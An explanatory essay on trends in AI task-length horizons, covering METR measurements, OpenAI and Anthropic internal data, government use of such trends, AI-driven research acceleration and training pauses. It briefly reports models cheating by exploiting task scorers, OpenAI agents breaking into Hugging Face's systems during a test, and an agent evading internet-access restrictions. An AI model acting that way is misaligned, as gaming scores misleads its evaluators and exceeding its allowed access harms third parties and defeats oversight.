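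Some models cheat, for example by exploiting the program that scores the task, so METR's reviewers look for attempts to cheat before they calculate a result. In June 2026, they found so many by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that its horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how they scored the cheating. The lowest figure counts cheating as failure and the highest counts it as success. If horizons double every 89 days, the gap between those two figures is more than a year of progress. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Even the lowest could be wrong, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

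### Software tasks and other work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends outside METR's own tasks and found exponential growth in other fields too, but with horizons of very different lengths. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were tens of times shorter than those for software, and self-driving improved more slowly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an official cannot apply the software figure to tax inspection or nursing.

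Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer scores every task, nobody else is involved, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Kwa and colleagues had rated their tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder, such as scarce resources, and no model they tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. Kwa and colleagues answer that success on the messier tasks was lower but did not seem to be improving more slowly. That supports using the trend to forecast how fast AI will improve, but not treating the measured task lengths as the lengths AI can handle in real work.

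In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus objected to using human time as a measure of difficulty. Fithian's results partly support his objection, since human time predicts difficulty for AI poorly on tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, but fairly well outside that range.

METR has since added more open-ended tasks. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's newest update on what public models can do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse when a task required judgement. METR asked them to design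 new tests for AI models, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

One likely reason for the gap is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success, works best when a computer can immediately check whether an answer is right. Nobody can check a new research direction that way. METR's Matt Putz expects trends for such work to remain hard to establish.

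### Evidence from real work

In a 2025 experiment, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR has had trouble repeating the study. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many programmers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer shows how much they get done.

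OpenAI has instead studied the tasks its own researchers give to AI agents. Its *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 groups the tasks by how long a person would need to do them and estimates how many the agents complete on their own.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
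| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The last two rows come from fitting METR's curve to the two percentages in each column, with the tasks placed at the logarithmic midpoint of their range. A fit to two points is very rough, and the 80% values lie well outside the data. Still, the estimates suggest why people disagree about OpenAI's figures. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly grew, because success improved proportionally more on long tasks than on shorter ones.

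In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam focuses on the length of tasks AI can complete with an 80% success rate. He calculates that this horizon is 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

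Part of this gap comes from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that a specialist can be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore count as nearly three hours on METR's scale. OpenAI's success rates also depend on which tasks its researchers give the agents. Researchers may assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. The rates also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

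### How governments use such trends

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that new models exceeded even the faster trend.

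If capability doubles every eight months, it grows eightfold in two years. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows eightfold in 14 months and 34-fold in two years. A department that used the first estimate to schedule new defences would have planned to finish them ten months too late. However, the institute measured the ability its government was worried about, which the export officials of the 1990s never managed, and it revised the estimate when new data came in.

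Broader official outlooks don't assume a single rate of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, allows for anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration by 2030. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published scenarios for 2030 in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Officials can use such scenarios to check whether a plan would work under each outcome, but they can't use them, as they could use Moore's Law, to decide when to make a purchase or when a rule should expire.

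### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps researchers build better AI, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and the line would bend upwards. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is then

4 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) months

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. The formula gives an infinite time horizon after 40 months, so the assumption must fail before then. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built this kind of acceleration into *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very fast progress. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

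METR looked for this feedback at Anthropic, where its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that using AI in research caused about 80% of the speed-up. METR thought that events such as a hiring spree or a single breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but that they could not explain why it had lasted.

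Outsiders cannot check that 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. But the programmers in METR's 2025 experiment also believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

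The acceleration is also hard to see from outside the AI companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that the public models alone are consistent with an unchanged rate, apart from one jump with Mythos. Anthropic's unreleased models make the case for acceleration much stronger. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so the index's recent rise of 14 or 15 points a year implies a doubling every four months. If the best models everywhere sped up as much as Anthropic's, the doubling time would fall to about two months.

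### Limits and pauses

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an online essay from early 2026, argues that the fast growth since 2024 is temporary. Much of it came from expanding reinforcement learning during post-training, which had typically used only a hundredth as much computing as pre-training. If the computing used for post-training grows tenfold a year, it will match pre-training in two years and can then grow only as fast as total training computing. The essay therefore forecast slower growth starting in 2026 or 2027. The newest results do not clearly show a slowdown, but one is hard to rule out because METR has difficulty measuring the best models.

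Money and the supply of AI chips limit the total, and new data centres have to wait for power stations and grid connections. If each doubling of the horizon takes the same multiple of computing, slowing from the recent fivefold yearly growth to the 2.5-fold growth in chip supply stretches a four-month doubling time to

4 × log(5) / log(2.5) ≈ 7 months

which is about the original rate since 2019. Better algorithms would offset part of this.

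Companies can also decide to stop training or releasing models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and all testing and use with tools for its most capable models. OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

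These pauses seem to have delayed OpenAI only briefly. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that the model matches Anthropic's newest, Claude Fable 5.2, on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, a two-week halt leaves it only about 10% below the forecast. A six-month halt by every developer would leave it at about a quarter of the forecast.

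A forecaster could not have predicted from past data when OpenAI would pause. The same is true of the longer, industry-wide slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang disagreed. A pause can also slow releases more than research. METR's chart dates public models by their release, so its line would flatten if a company kept improving a model without releasing it.

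### The straight line and the forecasters

Since some causes could speed up the trend and others could slow it, there is a reasonable argument for simply extending it. When METR compared several curves in 2025, an exponential fitted the horizons much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the early data produce very different ceilings. More elaborate models have to assume how much AI speeds up research or how soon ideas become harder to find, and nobody has measured either well. A METR researcher has published a simpler version of the AI Futures Project's model that makes fewer such assumptions. The records of older technologies also favour simple trends, although they concern costs rather than abilities.

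This argument's weakness is that it leaves open which trend line to extend. Ajeya Cotra, who had used biological anchors to forecast transformative AI around 2050, now works at METR. On 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, she forecast the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She raised her central forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

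Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too low. Extending the trend since 2023 from Opus 4.5 would have given about 41 hours for the end of 2026, and extending the trend since 2024 would have given about 110. METR's original tasks cannot show which of these three forecasts was closest, because they do not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has estimated from Anthropic's index that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is above Cotra's central forecast but within her range.

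Forecasters who thought directly about AI's effect on research also underestimated it, if METR's findings at Anthropic are right. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.
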